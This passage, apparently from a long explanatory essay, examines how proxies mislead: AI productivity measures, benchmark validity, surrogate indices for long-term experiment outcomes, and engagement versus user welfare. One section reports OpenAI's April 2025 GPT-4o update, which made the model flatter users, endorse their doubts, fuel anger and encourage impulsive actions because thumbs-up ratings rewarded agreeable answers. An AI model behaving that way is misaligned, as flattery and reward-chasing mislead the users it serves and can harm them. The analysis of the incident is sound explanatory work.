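Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate the benefit, because people take on different work when AI makes it quick. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on analysis without AI and ten hours using AI for work that would otherwise have taken 90. The week's output would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the researcher appears three times as fast. But if 80 of those 90 hours would have been spent making charts worth only a tenth as much per hour as the analysis, the week's output is worth 30 + 10 + 8 = 48 hours of analysis. Without AI, the researcher would have done 40 hours of analysis, so the true gain is 20 per cent.

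In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) conducted between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three questions asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These are respondents' own estimates, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

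Records of real work can also overstate productivity gains. METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved in January 2026. The estimates ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on tasks where they used the agent, but METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain.

### More merged code at one company

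In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mostly used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

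A company can reach a target for the number of pull requests without doing more work if developers split each change into smaller ones. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. Pull requests rose when each developer started using AI, but changed only slightly across the company on the date of the announcement.

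It is less clear how much of the doubling came from AI, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. For their main estimate, He and colleagues compare developers within the same calendar month, which implies a gain of 46 per cent at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods put the average gain at 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience.

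Over the same period, a merge became weaker evidence that a person had reviewed the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. By these figures, the number of pull requests per developer with such a comment rose only from about eight to nine a month, while the total number per developer doubled.

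This doesn't prove that quality fell. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the new features were worth having.

### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper from May 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

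| Measure | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | Not reported | 30.5% |

The interactive agents included Claude Code, which ran on successive Claude models up to Opus 4.5 during the study, and OpenAI's Codex. The headline comparison, between 180 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases, slightly exaggerates the gap because it includes commits from autonomous agents, which could not publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 145 per cent, still almost five times the increase in releases. The rise in releases came mainly from users of Claude Code, at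 29 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for Codex.

Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to become busier. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 per cent rise in commits. A bias of that size would leave most of the 109 per cent rise from interactive agents unexplained, but it could explain the smaller rise in releases if it affected releases as strongly.

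Their explanation for the drop is that each stage also needs human effort, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, output would be

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

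where C is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and no further amount of code would add even one more percentage point unless people also put in more effort.

The amount of code is a poor guide to how useful AI has been. In July 2026, METR (2026) considered an eightfold rise in code output among researchers at Anthropic. That rise could reflect coding that was at least 23 times as fast, if the extra code was worth little, or a much smaller speedup, if the extra code was worth more.

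Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though barely in one marketplace. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

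### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Conversations have no tests that a language model can pass or fail, so developers often rely on what users and trained raters like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

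The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so their ratings can reward flattery. (Training hard on a learned score of this kind can also make answers worse while the score rises, which researchers call overoptimisation.)

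Before OpenAI released the update, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new model in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation, so the company had no score to weigh against the positive results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

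OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy and let some users try models before launch.

The A/B test failed for a different reason than the offline evaluations. It recorded whether users liked the answers, and users can like an answer that gives them bad advice. The testers' doubts were right, but this does not show how far to trust such doubts in general, because OpenAI did not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble.

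### What benchmark scores can still show

Benchmarks remain useful for measuring narrow abilities. METR had estimated from separate benchmark tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed about half the time on work that takes a person an hour. On the 18 tasks from real projects, which took people 1.3 hours on average, the model passed the tests 38 per cent of the time. The estimate was a fair guide to whether the model's code would work, but not to whether it was good enough to merge.

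Maintainers also saw some improvement as scores rose. In METR's March 2026 study, both the test results and the maintainers' acceptance rate rose considerably between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR advises against discarding benchmarks and recommends treating them as one piece of evidence. Benchmarks are also easy to repeat, while maintainers have little time.

A more basic objection from reviews of benchmark validity is that many benchmarks have not been shown to measure what they are supposed to. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how benchmarks define abilities, choose tasks and score answers, all of which affect construct validity. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a benchmark of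 500 tasks, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that a model is better. OpenAI's 2026 audits also show that many faulty tasks can remain after expert screening.

Models with nearly equal test scores can also differ in the quality of their code. On the 95 tasks in METR's maintainer study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality.

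## Predicting long-term outcomes from short experiments

METR could compare test results directly with maintainers' reviews because a maintainer can review a model's code as soon as it passes the tests. A video service that has tested a new recommender for two weeks doesn't yet know what share of members will still subscribe in six months. It has to predict that share from what members did during the test, and the prediction is another proxy.

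The simplest prediction is that the early effect will last. If the new recommender raises daily viewing by 1 per cent in two weeks, the service assumes that viewing will still be 1 per cent higher after six months, perhaps with a correction factor applied. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate, and the participants in their workshop broadly agreed that it is often hard to improve on. But some outcomes are too rare to measure usefully over a short period. Few people book a trip in any given fortnight, so a travel site may learn more from other signs that people intend to book.

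### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several early outcomes into one prediction. The method needs past records of how members behaved early on and whether they stayed, plus data from the experiment on which recommender each member had and how they behaved in the first two weeks. The service uses the past records to learn how early behaviour predicts staying, applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment, and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

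In this made-up example, the service uses only hours watched:

| Viewing in the first two weeks | Past members who stayed six months | Old recommender's group | New recommender's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 hours | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 hours | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Over 15 hours | 95% | 20% | 25% |

The average prediction is 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 85 + 0.2 × 95 = 82.5 per cent for the old recommender and 83.75 per cent for the new one. The estimated six-month effect is therefore 1.25 percentage points, although nobody in the experiment has been observed for six months.

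In symbols, the surrogate index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early outcomes, and X is what the service knew about the member before the test. If the relationship is linear, the estimated long-term effect is the sum of the early effects, each multiplied by its regression coefficient. Suppose an extra hour of viewing predicts 0.4 points more retention and an extra day of use predicts 0.5. A recommender that adds one hour and half a day then has a predicted effect of 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 points. The past records supply the weights, so managers don't have to guess how much each early outcome matters.

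The idea of using a surrogate outcome comes from medicine, where researchers may measure the size of a tumour because counting deaths would take years. *Informed decision-making* sets out the standard for surrogates that the statistician Prentice proposed in 1989. A test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. His main criterion is that the surrogate captures the whole connection between the treatment and the outcome, so once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient had should not change their prediction of the outcome.

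Athey and colleagues call this condition surrogacy. For the video service, it means that among otherwise similar members who watched ten hours in the first fortnight, the same share must stay for six months whichever recommender they had. The method also requires comparability, which means that ten hours of viewing must predict the same chance of staying in the experiment as it did in the past records. This could fail if the service had raised its price since then, because members who watch ten hours might now be more likely to leave. Random assignment ensures that the experiment measures the early effects correctly, but it does not guarantee surrogacy or comparability.

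*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of surrogates in medicine, calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Athey and colleagues argue that several surrogates together can come closer to meeting it than one can. They imagine a shop that has learned from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. If the shop then runs a clickbait advertisement, clicks rise but interest in the product doesn't, so an index based on clicks alone predicts too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the shop's website would probably reduce the error, because people who were tricked into clicking soon leave.

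Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised experiment of a job-training programme in California, with four sites and nine years of results. They hid the later results from one site, Riverside, and the records of who had received the training at the other three. They then predicted the programme's long-term effect at Riverside from the early results there. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the measured nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller. Without the method, that gain in precision would require about 2.4 times as many participants.

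The test is encouraging, but Athey and colleagues needed the nine-year results to know that six quarters were enough. Someone using the method on a new programme would not know how many quarters of data to collect. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies of the same kind.

### How a good surrogate can predict the wrong sign

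A treatment can improve a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this the surrogate paradox. A small model shows how it happens:

Y = 0.5S − W

Suppose a member's long-term satisfaction is Y = 0.5S − W, where S is hours watched and W is 1 for the new recommender and 0 for the old one. Everyone in the past records had the old recommender, so for them Y = 0.5S. If the new recommender raises viewing by one hour, the surrogate index estimated from those records predicts a gain of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but the true effect is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5.

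The term −W is the harm that the new recommender causes other than by changing viewing time. For example, it might start episodes automatically, which adds hours but irritates members. The past records don't show this harm because nobody in them had the new recommender. A larger experiment would make the service more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

The sign can be wrong even if the recommender affects satisfaction only through viewing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy also rules out unobserved causes that the early and late outcomes share. Let U be a member's free time, and suppose that

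S = U + W and Y = U − 0.5S

Members with more free time watch more and are more satisfied, but extra viewing itself makes them less satisfied. In the past records, viewing (S) equals free time (U), so satisfaction (Y) is again 0.5S. The index therefore predicts that the new recommender will raise satisfaction by 0.5, but the true effect is again −0.5.

Averages can also hide who gained and who lost. Suppose 80 keen members each watch two hours more and would have renewed anyway, while 20 casual members each watch three hours less and five of them cancel. Average viewing rises by (160 − 60) / 100 = 1 hour, but the service loses five members. An index that gives every hour the same weight would predict a gain. The service could avoid this error by fitting separate predictions for keen and casual members, if it can tell them apart before the test.

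The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. Researchers gave drugs to 2,309 such patients and, for 1,727 of them, found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to stay on that drug or switch to a placebo.

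After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.5), causing about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

Every patient in the comparison had taken a drug that suppressed their extra beats, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the deaths. Extra beats really were correlated with death, but that correlation came from patients who had not taken these drugs, so it couldn't show what else the drugs would do.

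### Checking the assumptions

A company that has only past records and a short experiment can't test surrogacy. As Athey and colleagues explain, the test requires data on the treatment, the early outcomes and the long-term outcome for the same people, and neither source has all three. Companies that have kept some experiments running long enough to measure the long-term outcome can run the test.

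Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used the first 20 days of 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55. Treatment effects did not develop over time in the same way as the outcomes themselves (p = 0.00002), as they would have if surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear. The relationship between early and late effects also varied among experiments. In about 77 per cent of roughly 1,000 tests, the experiments most similar to a given one followed a significantly different pattern from the rest, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

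These results show that at least one of the assumptions fails at DoorDash, or that the relationships aren't linear. They don't measure how many launch decisions would have been wrong. Hartog and colleagues instead propose predicting late effects from the early effects in similar past experiments.

A violation can also be too small to detect but large enough to mislead. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) uses data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, in which the early outcome was a visit to the shop's website and the later one was a purchase. Chen repeatedly hid some of the purchases, estimated the effect with a surrogate index, and compared the estimate with the full result. The index was off by 24.9 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7.2 per cent of the time. A statistical check detected the violation in just 11 per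 cent of the trials, though it did detect the violation in an experiment with 14 million users.

The intervals were poor because they measure only random error. Sigerson and colleagues add that the intervals are often narrowest when the early outcomes explain little of the long-term outcome. An index that predicts almost the same retention for every member varies little, so its average has a narrow interval even if it is wrong.

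Chen recommends prediction-powered inference, a safer method, when some long-term outcomes are already known. Suppose a streaming service tests a recommender's effect on 90-day retention, and members join over 12 weeks. After four months, about a third of them have reached day 90. In that third, the index predicts an effect of 0.7 percentage points, but the real effect is 0.4, so it is 0.3 too high. If the index predicts an effect of 0.6 across all members, the corrected estimate is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points.

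The correction is sound only if the members who joined first resemble those who joined later. It also needs enough outcomes. In a sample of 30,000 users who rarely bought anything, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 85 per cent of the time. It can't help a service that must decide before anyone has reached the long-term date.

### Two-week and two-month decisions at Netflix

A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision, since a launch may depend only on whether the effect is positive. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked this with 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The tests compared 1,098 new versions, called arms, each with an existing one.

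For each arm, they made two estimates of the effect on a daily outcome averaged over 63 days. The direct estimate used all 63 days of data. The other used a surrogate index, which predicted the 63-day average from the outcome's daily values over the first 14 days. They trained the index either on the same members' behaviour before the test or on data from a similar test. With either training method, the average difference between the index estimate and the direct estimate was close to zero.

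The two methods led to the same conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues then looked at launches, assuming that Netflix would launch any version with a statistically significant gain. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day index, 79 per cent also had a significant gain over 63 days (the precision). Netflix would also have launched 65 per cent of all the versions with a significant 63-day gain (the recall). The abstract reports these figures as "79% and 65% recall", but the body of the paper makes clear that 79 per cent is the precision.

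High agreement and modest recall are compatible because most versions have no detectable benefit. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 versions have a significant gain over 63 days. The reported precision and recall then give these counts:

| | Launch on 63 days of data | No launch on 63 days of data |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch on the 14-day index** | 65 | 17 |
| **No launch on the 14-day index** | 35 | 883 |

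The methods agree on 948 of the 1,000 versions, or about 95 per cent, but 883 of those agreements are decisions not to launch. A manager who never launched anything would agree with the 63-day decision 90 per cent of the time but would have a recall of zero.

The paper also describes the 95 per cent as agreement between statistical tests, but this does not fit its other figures. About 79 per cent of the 63-day results and 86.5 per cent of the index results were not significant. The index must therefore have missed a significant effect in at least 7.5 per cent of arms, so the tests could have agreed in at most 92.5 per cent. The 95 per cent makes more sense as a count of launch decisions, which is how the paper's introduction and Sigerson and colleagues describe it.

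Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing justifies missing a third of the good versions. Two-week tests would let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 53 per cent more experiments to make up for the missed launches. This assumes that extra experiments take few resources, that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones, and that their benefits add up.

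Following the index would never have led to the launch of a version that was significantly harmful over 63 days. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that such mistakes are very rare. If about 90 of the 1,098 arms would have been launched, as the example above implies, and each launch had a 3 per cent chance of being harmful in this sense, the chance of seeing no harmful launches would still be about one in 15.

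The comparison is also easier than a real six-month forecast because the 63-day average includes the 14 days that the index uses, which are more than a fifth of the period. A recommender that raised viewing for two weeks and then had no effect would still have a positive average effect over the 63 days.

There is less evidence over longer periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of which customers to target, compared an index with revenue over 18 months.

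After the first month of data, the researchers could not distinguish the index's estimates of the treatment effect from estimates based on the full 18 months. But choosing whom to treat by revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to distinguish decisions based on the index from decisions based on the real outcome.

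### How often effects change sign

Most participants in the August 2026 workshop did not think that effects often change sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Sigerson and colleagues cite two sources in support: the Netflix study and a 2012 paper in which Microsoft researchers could not find any experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other.

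The participants named three exceptions: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments.

The clearest examples involve content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that favour quality, including those that demote clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users.

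YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A team that relied on the early results would have wrongly removed Facebook's quality terms and restored YouTube's trashy videos.

A plausible explanation is that people click on sensational items straight away but take longer to lose interest in a service full of them. Many participants in the earlier workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that lower-quality items attracted more engagement. But the evidence for the two reversals is less complete than a published experiment would provide. The two-year Facebook result comes from a 2023 book by Horwitz, and the YouTube figures come from an employee quoted in a 2018 book by Doerr. Cunningham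 and colleagues give no confidence intervals for either.

Search engines have a similar problem, because people who can't find what they want search again. The 2012 Microsoft paper, by Kohavi and colleagues, also describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries and revenue both rose because users had to search more and clicked on more ads. In a later experiment, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing deliberately made its results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

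The Bing fault is consistent with the Microsoft researchers' failure to find reversals. They looked for effects on a metric that changed sign over time, whereas the fault raised one metric while harming something else. Much of the evidence that reversals are rare also compares a metric only with itself. The Netflix study, for example, used early values of an outcome to predict a longer average of the same outcome, so it provides little evidence about whether a rise in clicks predicts a rise in retention.

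An effect can keep the same sign over time but change enough in size to reverse a decision. At Pandora, as described earlier, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. Suppose a music service adds advertisements that raise its revenue per hour of listening by 3 per cent and cut listening by 2 per cent after two months. Total revenue is then 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.009 times its original level, a gain of about 1 per cent. If the loss of listening doubles to 4 per cent after a year, revenue is 1.03 × 0.96 = 0.989 times its original level, a loss of about 1 per cent.

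Airbnb found that the short-run and long-run effects of a price change can have different signs because of the time between booking and arrival. This has little to do with users changing their minds. For example, a short test of higher prices in March might count the guests who decline to book a summer stay then but miss those who book one in June.

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. As described earlier, companies don't choose at random which tests to prolong, so the long tests could contain fewer reversals than a random sample, while the published examples probably contain more. Nobody can say which bias is larger without a record of all the experiments.

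The Microsoft researchers' standard is also hard to meet, because it requires two significant results. Suppose an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the early effect but only a 12 per cent chance of detecting the late one, as in the small retention test described earlier. If the two results are independent, fewer than one in ten true reversals would produce significant results in both directions, and the rest would look like effects that had faded.

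The participants' judgement still deserves weight, because they have seen many experiments that their companies never published. It is most credible for routine changes measured by the same metric throughout, where the Netflix results support it. It is a poor guide for changes to content quality, advertising or prices, which the participants themselves treated separately. Even a low rate of reversal matters for platforms that make many changes. If a company launches 1,000 changes a year on the basis of short tests and the effects of 1 per cent later reverse, it adopts ten harmful changes a year that looked like successes in the tests.

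## What users do and what they value

Even if the video service could wait indefinitely and measure retention without error, it would know only how many members each recommender keeps, not how much each one benefits them. Inferring benefit from retention requires an argument that links behaviour to value. The argument is that people choose what benefits them and the service's log records their choices, so if members use the service more, it must benefit them more.

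Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) says that online platforms rely on this idea throughout their models of users. The paper gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

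### Activity that nobody chose

Not every event in a log is a user's choice. If the next episode starts automatically after a user has fallen asleep, the log still shows another hour of viewing. Even a deliberate action can be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a person who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys and may be interested in the awards, the artist or the dress.

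Default settings also affect what users appear to choose. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document, quoted in a court case, about a setting that hides the number of likes. When the setting was off by default, 0.72 per cent of people turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35 per cent left it on. At least one of these figures must therefore be a poor measure of how many people want like counts hidden.

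A video service can correct some of these errors, for instance by counting only episodes that members start themselves. It is harder to correct retention figures for members who forget to cancel.

### The pull of one more episode

Users who act on impulses they later regret don't always choose what benefits them. Kleinberg and colleagues model such a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive one that reacts only to the current item and a reflective one that thinks ahead. The model counts the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stop.

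On the video service, let v be the average value of an episode to a member who still wants to watch, and let W be the value of spending the same time on something else. After each episode, there is a probability q that the member would benefit from another. There is also a probability p that the episode makes the member start the next one regardless, a property that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. The expected number of episodes in a session is

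E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the member's expected net benefit is

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the episodes the member wants to watch, and the second covers those watched on impulse afterwards. The impulsive episodes bring no benefit, and each uses up time worth W. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective side stays away from the service and both quantities are zero.

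The table sets W at 1 and compares several changes the service might make.

| Version of the service | v | q | p | Episodes per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Series that hold members' interest for longer | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Some cliffhangers | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Many cliffhangers | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
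| Even more cliffhangers | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded series | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

Better series and added cliffhangers each lengthen the average session from five episodes to six. They would score equally in an A/B test on viewing time, although better series raise the benefit to members and cliffhangers cut it by 40 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, that happens when p is about 0.71 and sessions average 7.5 episodes, and members quit if p is any higher.

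A perfect measure of retention would not reveal the decline either. A member who gains 0.2 from each session keeps coming back, just like one who gains 2.5. In practice members differ, so some would leave earlier, and the drop in retention would give some warning. But the model also assumes that members correctly predict how much they will overwatch. Those who underestimate it could keep subscribing even when it leaves them worse off.

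Self-control isn't the only issue. Members choose every episode of the padded series deliberately and watch twice as many, but they gain less because each episode is worth less. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a long set of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Moreishness is not always harmful. If the cliffhangers that raised p to 0.5 also raised the average value of an episode from 1.5 to 1.9, the net benefit would be 3.5, higher than without them. Engagement is a good guide to benefit when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The model shows that more use can mean less benefit, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does on a given platform.

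### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted to see. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes.

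In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The extension covered the page while it ran so that participants would not see the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then went through both sets in a random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

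Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. The algorithm's political tweets contained much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and readers felt angrier too (by 0.37).

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. This fits what users said about tweets in general, since people may well read more when the tweets are a little better. The conflict is over political tweets, which the algorithm selected because it predicted that people would engage with them, but which people wanted less than tweets chosen only for being recent.

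Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person wanted most from the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want therefore has its own bias, at least if the goal includes civil debate.

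That bias may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the simulated feed contained much less hostility and did not favour the reader's own side more than the other feeds did. But the simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, so it can't show what a platform could do with its full supply. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating 20 tweets in a row may have tired them.

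### Giving up Facebook for four weeks

Another way to test whether people choose what benefits them is to take the product away. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people reported greater well-being than those who kept their accounts. They spent less time online and more time on other activities, such as socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. They were less politically polarised but knew less about the news.

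After a month away from Facebook, participants in the experiment used it less and placed a lower monetary value on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay, may overstate Facebook's benefit. Participants may have overestimated how much they would miss it. But the month away could also have weakened a habit or helped them find substitutes, in which case their earlier valuations could have been accurate at the time.

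In an earlier summary of the experiment, Allcott and Braghieri judged that such biases were probably minor compared with the large surplus that Facebook generates. The two summaries are compatible, because people can overvalue a product and still benefit from it. On this evidence, behaviour exaggerates Facebook's value, but that value may still be positive.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

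Even if people make no mistakes, they can use a product more without benefiting more. Someone deciding whether to join a social network takes it as given that others use it. Their choice shows whether joining is better for them than being left out, but not whether they are better off because the network exists.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both comparisons in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they might later draw a random offer, which would take effect only if the student's answers implied accepting it, so a student who exaggerated could miss an offer they would have liked.

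They then asked students the same question but had them assume that all the other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate for payment. Finally, they asked students to value a deactivation that covered every participating student, including themselves. The table gives current users' average answers.

| What would happen for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
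|---|---|---|
| Only the student deactivates | Would need to be paid $55 | Would need to be paid $47 |
| The student deactivates after the others have been asked to | Would need to be paid $39 | Would need to be paid $37 |
| All participating students deactivate | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual measure of a platform's value compares having it with being without it while everyone else has it. By that measure, TikTok was worth $55 to its average user, but compared with a campus where no one had TikTok, it was worth minus $24. The difference implies that being without TikTok while everyone else has it is $79 worse, on average, than having no TikTok on campus. A user can therefore rationally keep an account and still wish the platform did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and stress that it doesn't require a lack of self-control.

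The averages don't show how much users disagreed. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid for a campus-wide deactivation. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83 per cent of the students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to remove it. Users who wished the platforms gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which have little social side, and found that people still valued them when everyone would lose them. A general dislike of technology is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

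The exact figures are less certain. Only 57 per cent of the people who started the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study thought there was about a 45 per cent chance of this. Those who thought it more likely gave the platform an even lower value, which suggests that doubt about whether the deactivation would happen did not cause the result.

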